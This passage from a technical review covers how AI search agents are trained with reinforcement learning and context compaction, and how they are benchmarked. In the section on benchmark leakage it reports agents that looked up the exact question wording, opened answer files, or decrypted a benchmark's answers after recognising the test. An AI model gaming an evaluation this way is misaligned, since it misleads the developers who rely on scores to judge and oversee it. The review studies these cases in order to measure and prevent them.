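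The final reward also becomes less informative, because GRPO gives the same credit to all 100 searches in an attempt instead of to three. Averaging out the errors in credit takes many long attempts, which take a lot of compute to collect.

### Updating without the slowest attempts

Suppose eight processors each run one attempt. Seven finish in 2 minutes and the last takes 20. If training starts only when all eight are done, seven processors wait 18 minutes each, so 126 of the group's 160 processor-minutes (79%) are idle.

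Asynchronous training avoids the wait by running attempts and updates at the same time. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a software package for this, describes two pools of processors. One generates attempts continuously, pausing only to load new weights, while the other trains on whichever attempts have finished when it needs a batch. Xie and colleagues trained QUEST with 16 processors in each pool.

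Gao and colleagues used this design to allow 128 turns per attempt in ASearcher, compared with four in Search-R1. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it first on questions of mixed difficulty and then only on those that needed at least five tool calls. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 58.7% on GAIA and from 28.7% to 51.1% on Xbench-DeepSearch. These gains come from the whole training recipe, so they do not isolate the effect of the higher turn limit. But accuracy did rise when the trained agent was forced to take more turns.

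The paper's headline figures for its longest attempts are more than 100 tool calls and 400,000 written tokens, although a later passage gives peaks of about 70 calls and 150,000 tokens. Attempts of either length fit in the context window because the harness never gives the model the whole history at once. It drops old reasoning, keeps short versions of the model's thoughts and its tool calls, and passes on only the most recent 25,000 characters. The model also summarises each web page itself, and reinforcement learning trains it to write both the summaries and the search queries. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller agents from Qwen2.5 base models. The 7-billion-parameter agent never learned to open pages usefully, but the 14-billion-parameter agent did.

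If training continues without waiting for slow attempts, their data is stale when it reaches the trainer, because the policy may have changed several times. The ratio ρ in the GRPO objective partly corrects for this, token by token. But *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that the text before each token still comes from the old policy. If an old version of the policy opened with "Burma history" and the current one never would, the attempt mostly teaches the model to recover from a position it no longer gets into.

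GRPO reintroduces some waiting because it can't compute an advantage until every attempt at the question has finished. *FlashREINFORCE* makes the same number of attempts, but each at a different question, so each attempt can be used for training as soon as it ends. It also adds a gate for attempts generated by a policy that differs too much from the current one. Accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 updates in the run without the gate but kept improving in the run with it.

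In *Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the training program starts about twice as many attempts as it needs. Once enough have finished, it interrupts the rest and resumes them at the next training step from their last completed turn. *FALCA* (2026) sets a time limit for each attempt so that one slow web page can't block the batch, and scores the individual turns of finished attempts while the others are still running.

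### How laboratories' agents deal with old results

Kimi-Researcher, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a commercial research agent like OpenAI's deep research. Gao and colleagues collected both agents' official scores in 2025 and compared them with ASearcher's. The last column is a 500-question sample of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge:

| Agent | GAIA | Xbench-DeepSearch | Frames | Humanity's Last Exam |
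|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 67.0% | – | – | 26.6% |
| Kimi-Researcher | – | 69.0% | 78.8% | 26.9% |
| ASearcher, one run | 58.7% | 51.1% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| ASearcher, 16 runs combined | 71.8% | 75.0% | 83.4% | 24.6% |

ASearcher matched the commercial agents only after 16 separate runs on each question, with another model combining their conclusions.

*MiroThinker* (2025) describes an open agent that keeps all its thoughts and actions in the context window but drops the results of earlier tool calls. On the Burma question, the passage on Naratheinkha would eventually disappear, while the model's note that it needs Naratheinkha's father would stay. If the model later needs something from a dropped result that it did not write down, it has to search again. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) adds an outer loop that can abandon an attempt and begin again with only the original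 question.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a Heavy Mode for Alibaba's agent. Several agents work on the question in parallel, and each condenses its findings into a report because passing on the full histories would take too much computation. A final step combines the reports. Heavy Mode scored 58.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4% for the ordinary agent.

The crudest of these remedies is to restart. Whenever the history reaches a set length without an answer, the harness deletes it and asks the question again. On BrowseComp, this raised the score of the 35-billion-parameter Iris model from 64.7% to 82.2% and that of the 397-billion-parameter model from 72.6% to 88.6%. Restarting needs no special training, since a restarted attempt begins like any other new attempt.

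Pang and colleagues object that restarts raise the score without making the agent better at searching. Let p be the chance that one attempt solves the question and e the chance that it runs out of room. With up to K attempts, the chance of success is

p · (1 − e^K) / (1 − e)

If p is 0.4 and e is 0.2, the formula gives 0.50 for six attempts. By the same formula, unlimited restarts would account for the smaller Iris model's whole gain if about 21% of its attempts ran out of room. The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, which overstates the benefit of restarts because the questions that exhaust the window are probably harder. Liu and colleagues report results with and without restarts for a similar reason. Users may still prefer the better answer despite the extra searching.

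### Discarding passages one by one

A restart throws away the useful evidence with the rest. Context-1, Chroma's search agent, instead learns which passages to discard. Its window is only 32,768 tokens, and after every turn the harness adds a line with the current count, such as "[Token usage: 14,203/32,768]", because the model has no other reliable way to track how much room is left.

The harness then applies two limits. Above the soft limit, it shortens search results to fit the remaining space and shows a message suggesting that the model discard some passages or finish. Chroma shows this message only during training. Above the hard limit, the harness rejects every tool call except the one that discards passages, so the model has to make room or return its list of documents.

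The harness also prevents repeats. Agents tend to reuse the same keywords, which bring back the same passages, so the harness records the identifier of every passage it returns and excludes that passage from later searches. On the Burma question, a first search might return passages on Naratheinkha, Sithu II and a temple. The model discards the last two and searches for "Naratheinkha father". The passage on Naratheinkha matches that query well, but it is excluded, so one on Narathu has a better chance of appearing. The drawback is that a passage discarded by mistake won't come back either.

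When the model discards a passage, the passage leaves its context but stays in the harness's record. Chroma computes the trajectory-recall reward from the full record, so the model still gets credit for finding a relevant passage that it later wrongly discards.

Training raised the accuracy of these decisions from 0.824 to 0.941. If accuracy here means the share of discarded passages that were irrelevant, mistaken discards fell from about one in six to one in seventeen. The lower figure is for the model Context-1 started from, so the gain includes the effects of both imitation and reinforcement learning.

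A tight context window can still hurt performance. When Chroma gave some large commercial models 200,000 tokens and removed the discarding tool, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on Chroma's finance tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Chroma attributes this to models tending to finish too early when they are repeatedly told to discard or finish. These models had not trained in Chroma's harness, and on BrowseComp-Plus the change made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.87 and 0.86). So the result is mainly a reason not to impose a small budget on a model that has not trained in the harness.

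### Compaction and the weight of each piece

Pruning keeps passages in their original wording. Chroma preferred it because a summary can lose details that matter later. But a search with hundreds of tool calls may find more relevant text than any window can hold. Compaction replaces the history with a summary so the search can continue.

In Glasseek, when the history passes a threshold length, the harness uses a separate call to have the same model summarise everything so far, and the next turn starts from that summary. For the Burma question, the summary might read: "The king of 1171-1174 was Naratheinkha. I still need to find his father and the father's dynasty."

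Replacing the history with a summary splits the attempt into pieces for training. The update requires the probability of each token given the text the model had before it. Before the summary, that text was the full history, and afterwards it was the summary plus whatever came later. No single record contains both, so the training program has to process each piece separately, with the context that the harness saved at the time.

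The difficulty is how to add the pieces together. Suppose the model wrote 1,000 tokens in one attempt, 900 before the summary and 100 after it. In an unbroken attempt, GRPO averages over all the tokens, so each has a weight of 1/1,000. If the program averages each piece on its own and adds the results, the weights change:

| Piece | Tokens | Weight per token, averaged separately | Factor L_k/L | Weight per token, corrected |
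|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the summary | 900 | 1/900 | 0.9 | 1/1,000 |
| After the summary | 100 | 1/100 | 0.1 | 1/1,000 |

Without a correction, a token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece, and the whole attempt counts twice. Pang and colleagues multiply the advantage of piece k by L_k/L, its share of the tokens the model wrote in that attempt. Since (1/L_k) · (L_k/L) = 1/L, every token gets the weight it would have had if the attempt had not been split.

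The error matters most when only some attempts break into pieces. If two of five attempts at a question are right and three are wrong, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.10 and each wrong one −0.73, and the total is about zero. If one wrong attempt ran long and broke into three pieces, it would count three times and the total would fall to about −1.5. Long searches would then be penalized more than short ones for the same wrong answer. He et al. found a related distortion when their coding agent's records broke into pieces.

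Pang and colleagues' CM-GSPO builds on GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO. GRPO limits the probability ratio of each token separately. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole sequence, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is less sensitive to a few tokens whose probability has changed a lot. CM-GSPO computes this ratio for each piece, so the limit on an update still depends on where the summaries occur.

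They compared four versions of the 9-billion-parameter model. The BrowseComp figures are averages over three runs on 200 questions:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | Seal-0 | Xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.5% | 59.5% | 34.2% | 44.0% | 63.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 47.0% | 51.2% | 41.4% | 47.0% | 66.0% |
| With compaction | 55.0% | 55.7% | 42.3% | 48.0% | 65.0% |
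| With compaction and CM-GSPO | 61.6% | 64.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.7% |

Plain reinforcement learning made the model worse on both versions of BrowseComp. Pang and colleagues attribute this to searches that overflowed the context window and destabilised training. Compaction recovered most of the loss but did not improve on imitation on those two tests. Only the corrected version beat imitation on all five tests.

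The last step adds 6.6 points on BrowseComp, or about 13 questions in 200, and chance is an unlikely explanation because scores improved on every other test too. But the step changes both the weights and the way the program computes the ratios, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from L_k/L alone.

### Training the summaries as well

CM-GSPO leaves the summary's tokens out of the loss. If the model omits Naratheinkha's name from a summary and the search fails, training penalises the later queries but not the omission. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains the summaries too, using the same final reward. Its tests are coding tasks in which an agent repairs software or works in a terminal.

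One experiment tested whether summaries matter by using the same model for the tasks and changing only the model that wrote its summaries. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

The harness compacts the history into a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, at most three times per attempt, and keeps the last two turns in full. Training uses PPO with a single attempt per task. This avoids waiting for a group of attempts to finish, and PPO's critic can evaluate each token using the summary the model had at that point.

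Glasseek gives each attempt the same total weight, whereas Li and colleagues average over all the tokens in the batch. With their method, the number of pieces makes no difference, but an attempt with ten times as many tokens gets ten times the weight. Token averaging also carries a risk: in a *FlashREINFORCE* run that switched to it, 45.3% of attempts were hitting the length limit 150 updates later. Li and colleagues still found it essential. Their larger model scored 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified with it and 60.0% without it.

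PPO also needs a correction for how early each piece was written. It gives less credit to tokens far from the final reward. But if the program places the reward at the end of every piece, a summary written early in the attempt gets credit as if it came just before the success. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage in each piece by (γλ)^N, where γλ is PPO's discount per token and N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces. With a discount of 0.999 and 1,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.37. Dropping this correction lowered the score to 63.0%.

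The separate effect of training the summaries was less even. Li and colleagues compared the full method with a version that compacted during training but left the summaries out of the loss, as Glasseek does:

| Model and test | Before training | Summaries not trained | Summaries trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 30 billion, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5% | 12.4% | 20.2% |
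| 106 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| 106 billion, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 21.7% | 26.2% |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified are small, and for the larger model they are within the variation between runs. The gains on Terminal-Bench are much clearer. The larger model's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, but they became shorter when the loss excluded them.

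Li and colleagues also trained the larger model without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens, twice the size used with compaction. It reached 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so learning to summarise did slightly better than doubling the window. Adding compaction only after training lowered the smaller model's score from 52.5% to 48.2% but raised the larger model's from 58.3% to 62.5%. Because the effect varied, a developer who plans to use compaction in the finished agent should train with it.

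A poor summary may hurt a search agent more than a coding agent, because a coding agent that forgets a detail can often reopen the file, while a search agent may have to find the page again. Glasseek's results show that a search agent can improve a good deal without training its summaries, but Pang and colleagues did not test a version that trained them.

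## Testing a trained search agent

Accuracy alone does not show whether a correct answer came from searching or guessing, or whether a wrong one came from bad searching or from misreading good evidence. To tell these cases apart, developers need other measures as well as questions whose answers the model has not memorised and cannot find ready-made on the web.

### What to measure besides the answer

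Some tests list the documents each question needs. Low trajectory recall then means the agent never found the evidence. High trajectory recall with low output recall means it found the evidence and dropped it. The gap between trajectory recall and output recall was 28 points for the model Chroma started from and 10 points for Context-1, the trained version.

An agent that writes its own answers can also see the evidence and fail to use it. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a supporting passage as used if its content appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The four models they measured used 24.7% to 32.2% of these passages. Some unused passages may only have repeated what the agent already knew, but the rates are low enough that better searching alone would probably leave many questions unanswered.

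Recall is only as reliable as the list of relevant documents. In two tests of conflicting or misleading search results, Chroma found correct information in supposedly irrelevant documents, and useful web pages that were missing from the lists. A developer should read a sample of the attempts that combine a correct answer with low recall, because some are lucky guesses and others are good searches that found different evidence.

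It also helps to log the tokens and searches used per question, how many of those searches came after the agent already had all the evidence it needed, and whether each attempt produced an answer or stopped at a limit. Search training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so developers should rerun safety tests on the trained model.

### What each test can show

Wikipedia question sets such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue are convenient during training, because the searches are short and developers can all use the same corpus. They can show whether a small model is learning to search, but they are of little use for testing strong models, which score close to the maximum on HotpotQA and remember much of Wikipedia.

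BrowseComp is harder, with 1,266 questions and the live web to search, but strong models now answer most of the questions correctly. R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as a single agent, 93.3% for several agents working together, and 84.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 90.8% in agentic search for the later Claude Opus 5, probably also on BrowseComp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as state of the art in browsing, so the best score in December 2026 may be higher.

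That leaves little room to separate the best agents, and some of the remaining failures may come from faulty labels. According to a GitHub report, for instance, one reference answer misspells the name of the novelist Tobias Smollett. When agents search the live web, it's also unclear whether a low score is due to the search engine or the model.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) describes a version that avoids this problem by giving every agent the same corpus of about 100,000 documents. For each of the 830 questions in the final version, a program gathered evidence and people checked it. The corpus also includes distractors. A developer can change either the model or the retriever, keep the other fixed, and see which change raises the score.

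Searching 100,000 documents is much easier than searching the web. *CORE* (2026) also tests agents on the same questions with a corpus of 553 million web documents. If an agent does well on the small corpus and badly on the large one, its queries are probably not specific enough to find the right page among so many.

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus may measure different things. The best 7-billion-parameter model in *CAFE* scored 7.7%, the share of its answers that exactly matched the reference. Context-1 scored 87%, the share of questions for which it returned a document containing the answer. Context-1 is a much stronger searcher, but it did not have to write answers.

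LiveBrowseComp tests whether an agent can find facts too recent for it to have learned in training. Fan and colleagues had people write 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and a filter removed widely reported events. Reviewers dropped a question if they could find older evidence for all its recent facts, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

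Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which is 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
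| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The new questions might be harder, so Fan and colleagues gave both sets to people who had not written them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The loss of memorised knowledge is therefore the more likely explanation. MiniMax M2.5, which answered the most BrowseComp questions without search, came last of the 11 on the new test.

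A test like this goes out of date quickly. The questions date from the first half of 2026, so models trained since then may already know the facts. The questions are also on a public website, where an agent can find them. Anyone using the set today needs to repeat the run without search to see whether scores are still close to zero.

Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.4% on BrowseComp in a harness that does not summarise long histories. Pang and colleagues cite 83.4% for the same model from its developer's report.

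### Answers that leak onto the web

Benchmark answers spread through research papers, blog posts and code repositories, and an agent with web access can find them there. Pang and colleagues audited five open agents that do well on BrowseComp. A program flagged queries and page requests aimed at benchmark sites, and a language model then checked whether the returned text closely matched the question. They also measured accuracy with those sites blocked:

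| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy in those runs | Accuracy in those runs, sites blocked | Overall accuracy | Overall accuracy, sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

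The overall loss is roughly the share of leaked runs multiplied by the accuracy lost in them. For Agents-A1, 11.2% of runs leaked and accuracy on them fell by 45.1 points, which lowers the overall score by 5.1 points. The agent still solved almost half of the questions from its leaked runs when it couldn't reach the leaked answers. Counting all its leaked successes as failures would have taken 10.3 points off its score, about twice the real effect.

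Pang and colleagues define the leakage rate in two ways, as the share of runs that tried to reach benchmark material and as the share in which the returned text matched the question. The number of runs that exposed an answer may therefore be somewhat lower. The blocked scores don't depend on either definition.

The leaks took several forms. One agent reasoned that its question probably came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a dataset entry with the answer. Others opened answer files, read logs of earlier agents' attempts, or looked for the "ground truth answer" in a paper that discussed the question. Seeing the answer did not always matter, since the agent that searched for the exact wording had already worked out the same answer from other sources.

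*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

### Answers from memory

Blocking websites doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. Pang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the BrowseComp questions with no web or file access, and it answered up to 28% of them correctly. Open models built on one 35-billion-parameter model averaged only 1.5%. If GPT-5.5's score with search is 84.4%, up to a third of that score may not have required searching.

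A model that knows a great deal can reach these answers without having seen the test during training. It can guess a candidate that fits some of the clues, then use search to confirm it. This is often a sensible way to search, but a test that rewards it measures knowledge as well as search skill.

Fan and colleagues report even higher scores without search, up to 44.5% on BrowseComp for MiniMax M2.5. However, they counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, so a model that guesses gets four chances. If the attempts were independent, the average score for a single attempt could be anywhere from 14% to 44.5%, so these figures are not directly comparable with single-attempt scores.

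They also traced where the words in each query came from. If a passage names Naratheinkha and the agent then searches for "Naratheinkha father", the key information came from the search results. If the agent searches for "Narathu dynasty" before any passage has named Narathu, the key information came from its own memory. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on memory in this way, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

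In another experiment, Fan and colleagues removed all the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and left the misleading ones. The six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The result can also be read more favourably, since an agent should become less sure of an answer when a long search finds no support for it. But these agents went further and gave up correct answers, and the misleading documents had probably led them to wrong ones.

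### Three checks on a score

A developer can find out how much of a score comes from search by running the same questions three more times. The numbers below are invented, for an agent tested on 200 questions:

| Run | What the agent can use | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Open web | 124 (62%) |
| Blocked domains | Open web without benchmark material | 116 (58%) |
| No search | Memory only | 40 (20%) |
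| Gold evidence | The needed documents, placed in the prompt | 184 (92%) |

**Blocked domains.** The harness blocks dataset pages, code repositories and any address containing the test's name, and applies the same rules to queries and search results. It must also restrict the agent's code tool and file access, or the agent can use them to download the answers. In the example, leakage raised the score by four points. The filter can miss a blog post that quotes a question without naming the test, and it can block a repository that the agent has a legitimate reason to read. Reading some of the blocked requests helps catch both mistakes.

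In the **no-search run**, the model gets the same questions and answer format without tools. A few attempts per question are better than one, because a single attempt misses some of the answers the model can guess. The developer can then score only the questions the model didn't answer correctly without search. If the agent's 116 correct answers in the blocked run include 36 of the 40 questions it answered correctly without search, it solved 80 of the other 160, or 50%. When comparing several agents, the developer should remove every question that any of them answered correctly without search, so that all are scored on the same set.

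**Gold evidence.** The developer gives the model the documents the question needs and asks for the answer, which shows how well the agent would do if its searches were perfect. In the example, better searching could add at most about 34 points to the blocked score. The other 16 questions have faulty labels or need reasoning that the model can't do even with the evidence. Chroma notes that accuracy with gold evidence is high on BrowseComp-Plus, so search is the main obstacle there. This isn't true of every agent, since small models often answer wrongly even after retrieving the evidence.

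The gold-evidence run requires a test with evidence labels. BrowseComp-Plus has them, and its fixed corpus also prevents leaks from the open web, so it is the easiest place to run these checks.

### Varying attempts and turns

A score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many turns each attempt may last. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, varied these separately. Their measure, Pass@(K, T), is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each has at most T turns. With n recorded attempts at a task and c successes, they estimate it as

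1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the model is right 12.5% of the time but its score for eight attempts is 77%. A high value means that the model can reach the answer, not that a user who asks once will get it.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of attempts and kept the turn limit generous, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the untrained ones. When they fixed the number of attempts at eight and cut the turns, the advantage shrank or disappeared. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO:

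| Task | Turn limit | Untrained | Trained with the full limit | Trained with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | Quarter | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Grid navigation | Full | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Coding | Quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Coding | Full | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool calls | Quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Tool calls | Full | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Database queries | Quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
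| Database queries | Full | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

To find out why, they compared the next actions of both versions of the model in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the navigation ones. After a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

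Training Language Models to Search in Several Steps addresses this by drawing a random turn limit for each training question, at least a tenth of the full limit, and stating it in the prompt. The last column of the table shows the results. The method helped most when turns were scarce and did no harm when they were plentiful.

None of these tasks involves searching for documents, so applying the result to search agents is an inference, though a plausible one, because an agent that rewords a query that found nothing is also recovering from an error. An agent that looks much better than its untrained version with 100 turns may be no better with ten, so it is worth testing the agent at the turn limit users will get and at a few others.

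A restart gives a new attempt to an agent that runs out of turns. Glasseek scores 61.6% on BrowseComp with up to four restarts and 500 turns per attempt, but 54.5% on the first attempt alone. An agent that often runs out of turns gets more extra attempts than one that quickly gives wrong answers. Pang and colleagues recommend giving each question a single turn budget that restarts do not reset, and reporting the average number of turns and restarts beside the score.

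## Accuracy compared with hand-built pipelines

Papers on search agents usually report a large accuracy lead over RAG pipelines. That lead can come from letting the agent's model control its own search, but the agent may also have a better retriever. In addition, often only the agent's model has been trained on questions similar to the test questions.

Suppose an agent answers 80% of questions like the Burma question correctly and a pipeline answers 40%. The pipeline searches once with BM25 and passes the results to an off-the-shelf model. The agent uses a dense retriever and was trained on thousands of similar questions. Switching the pipeline to the dense retriever might raise its score to 50%, and also training its model to answer from the results might raise it to 60%. Letting the model choose its own searches would account for only the remaining 20 of the 40 points. No single experiment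 separates all three effects this cleanly, but several hold one or two of them fixed.

### Search-R1 against untrained systems

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1, which learns from the final answer alone, with three untrained systems that used the same corpus, retriever and number of passages per search. One searches once with the question itself, IRCoT alternates reasoning and searching in a fixed loop, and Search-o1 is a prompted agent. These are the exact-match scores at 7 billion parameters. The first three tests ask for single facts and the other four are multi-hop. Search-R1 has two columns because Jin and colleagues trained it from two starting models:

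| Test | One search | IRCoT | Search-o1 | Search-R1, from instruction-trained model | Search-R1, from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9% | 22.4% | 15.1% | 39.3% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 47.8% | 44.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 39.2% | 30.1% | 13.1% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | 29.9% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 14.9% | 17.6% | 41.4% | 38.2% |
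| MuSiQue | 5.8% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 20.8% | 22.4% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Average | 30.4% | 23.9% | 20.6% | 38.5% | 43.1% |

Jin and colleagues describe the result as a 41% improvement, which is the relative increase from 30.4% to 43.1%. With 3 billion parameters, the better Search-R1 model scored 32.5%, a 20% relative improvement over the 27.0% scored with a single search.

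IRCoT and Search-o1 both search repeatedly, yet on average they did worse than a single search. Extra searches probably give a weak model more chances to write a bad query or lose track of the question. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Search-o1 scored 31.0%, compared with 28.1% for the single search. Control over the search therefore seems to help only when a model is good enough to use it.

The pipelines in this comparison were also weak. Jin and colleagues left out pipelines with a reranker, which do well on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because they consider them too heavy and too dependent on engineering for each task. The experiment therefore shows a lead over a single plain search, but gives little evidence of how the agent compares with a well-built pipeline. Later work, such as *R²-Searcher* (2026), has often kept the design of comparing trained agents with untrained baselines.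 Its rerun of Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters averaged 31.0%, close to the original result, so the agent's own score is at least easy to reproduce.

### How much of the lead is better answering

Training on exact match teaches a model to answer in the form that the test accepts. Some of Search-R1's lead could come from this skill rather than from better searching.

Jin and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning without a search engine, which helps to estimate the size of this effect. Every score below comes from the same instruction-trained starting model at each size:

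| Parameters | Memory only, untrained | Memory only, trained | One search, untrained | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 13.4% | 22.4% | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| 7 billion | 18.1% | 27.1% | 30.4% | 38.5% |
| 14 billion | 22.7% | 33.9% | 28.1% | 43.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, training raised the memory-only scores by 9.0, 9.0 and 11.2 points, and Search-R1 beat RAG, which searches once, by 5.5, 8.1 and 15.2 points. At the two smaller sizes, Search-R1's lead over RAG was smaller than the gain from training a model that cannot search. At 14 billion parameters, the trained model without a search engine beat the untrained model with one.

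One gain can't simply be subtracted from the other, because training may help less when a passage already states the answer. The missing baseline is a pipeline whose model has had the same training. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) comes close to this for questions about images, running a trained agent and its untrained starting model through the same fixed RAG workflow. The trained model did better in that workflow too, and answered more questions correctly without searching. *s3* (2025) avoids the problem because a frozen model writes its answers.

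Better answering explains only part of Search-R1's lead. With the instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 beat the single search by an average of 2.5 points on single-fact tests and 12.5 points on multi-hop tests. Training without search helped more on single-fact tests, adding 10.8 points there and 7.8 on multi-hop tests, so Search-R1's extra gain on multi-hop questions must come mostly from searching. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 scored 14.6%, compared with 7.2% for the model trained without search and 5.8% for the untrained model with one search.

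### Prompted agents against engineered pipelines

A more demanding test gives the pipeline the parts that a professional would add. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with a pipeline that has a router, a rewriter and a reranker. The router decides whether a query needs a search. The rewriter has a language model draft a short answer and searches with that draft, because it resembles the documents more than the question does. The reranker sorts the top 20 results. The agent was an untrained model that could only search or answer, and it had to rely on its own decisions in place of these three parts.

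Each part was tested separately. F1 here combines how often the system searched when it should have with how often its searches were appropriate. NDCG@10 is a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Decision and measure | Test | Plain RAG | Engineered pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search (F1) | Finance questions | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
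| Whether to search (F1) | English grammar forum | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Whether to search (F1) | Checking factual claims | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| How to word the query (NDCG@10) | Average of four tests | 50.3 | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Which results to put first (NDCG@10) | Average of two tests | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |

The agent was good at recognising questions outside a clearly defined subject but did badly on factual claims. Its recall on the claims was 49.3%, so it failed to search for about half of those it should have checked. It probably judged many of them from memory, a mistake a router avoids because it has no memory to draw on. Ferrazzi and colleagues instead blame unnecessary searching, but an F1 of 64.6 implies that the agent rarely searched when it shouldn't have.

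The agent's advantage in wording queries came largely from Natural Questions, where it scored 51.7 against the pipeline's 43.9. On the finance and grammar tests, searching with the user's own words beat both kinds of rewriting.

The pipeline's clearest advantage came from its reranker. The agent was supposed to make up for poor results by searching again, but it searched again only 10% of the time, and on average 53% of the documents from the second search had already appeared in the first. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving the agent a reranker as well, which would remove this disadvantage while leaving the model in control.

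These questions have only 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents each on average, so most don't need a chain of searches. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained agent at Microsoft on harder questions from BRIGHT, which come from Stack Exchange forums and often share little wording with their relevant pages. The corpus had 5,650 web pages averaging 16,000 tokens each. The agent could send up to five queries at once, look for a phrase within a page, open a page, and summarise its findings when its context filled up.

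With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, the agent reached 49.6% on recall@1, the share of a question's relevant pages that the top result covers. A single search on the same engine reached 8.41%. Part of this gap comes from the engine, which Microsoft had tuned for speed and scale, sacrificing quality. A single search with the best embedding model reached 27.8%, so the agent still led by 22 points while using a weaker search engine.

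Some of that lead could come from the agent reading pages before ranking them, as a reranker does. Suresh and colleagues included systems in which a language model reranks the results, but the best baseline with a reasoning step reached only 26.0%. That baseline splits the question into parts and merges the results. No single tool explains the lead either. With GPT-5-mini as the model, the full agent's recall@1 was 43.5%, and removing any one of the summaries, the semantic search within pages or the multiple queries left it between 43.3% and 46.3%.

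The two studies disagree mainly because their agents behaved differently. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent almost always stopped after one search, which made it effectively a pipeline without a reranker. The Microsoft agent made between four and five tool calls per question and could read whole pages.

### When the corpus grows

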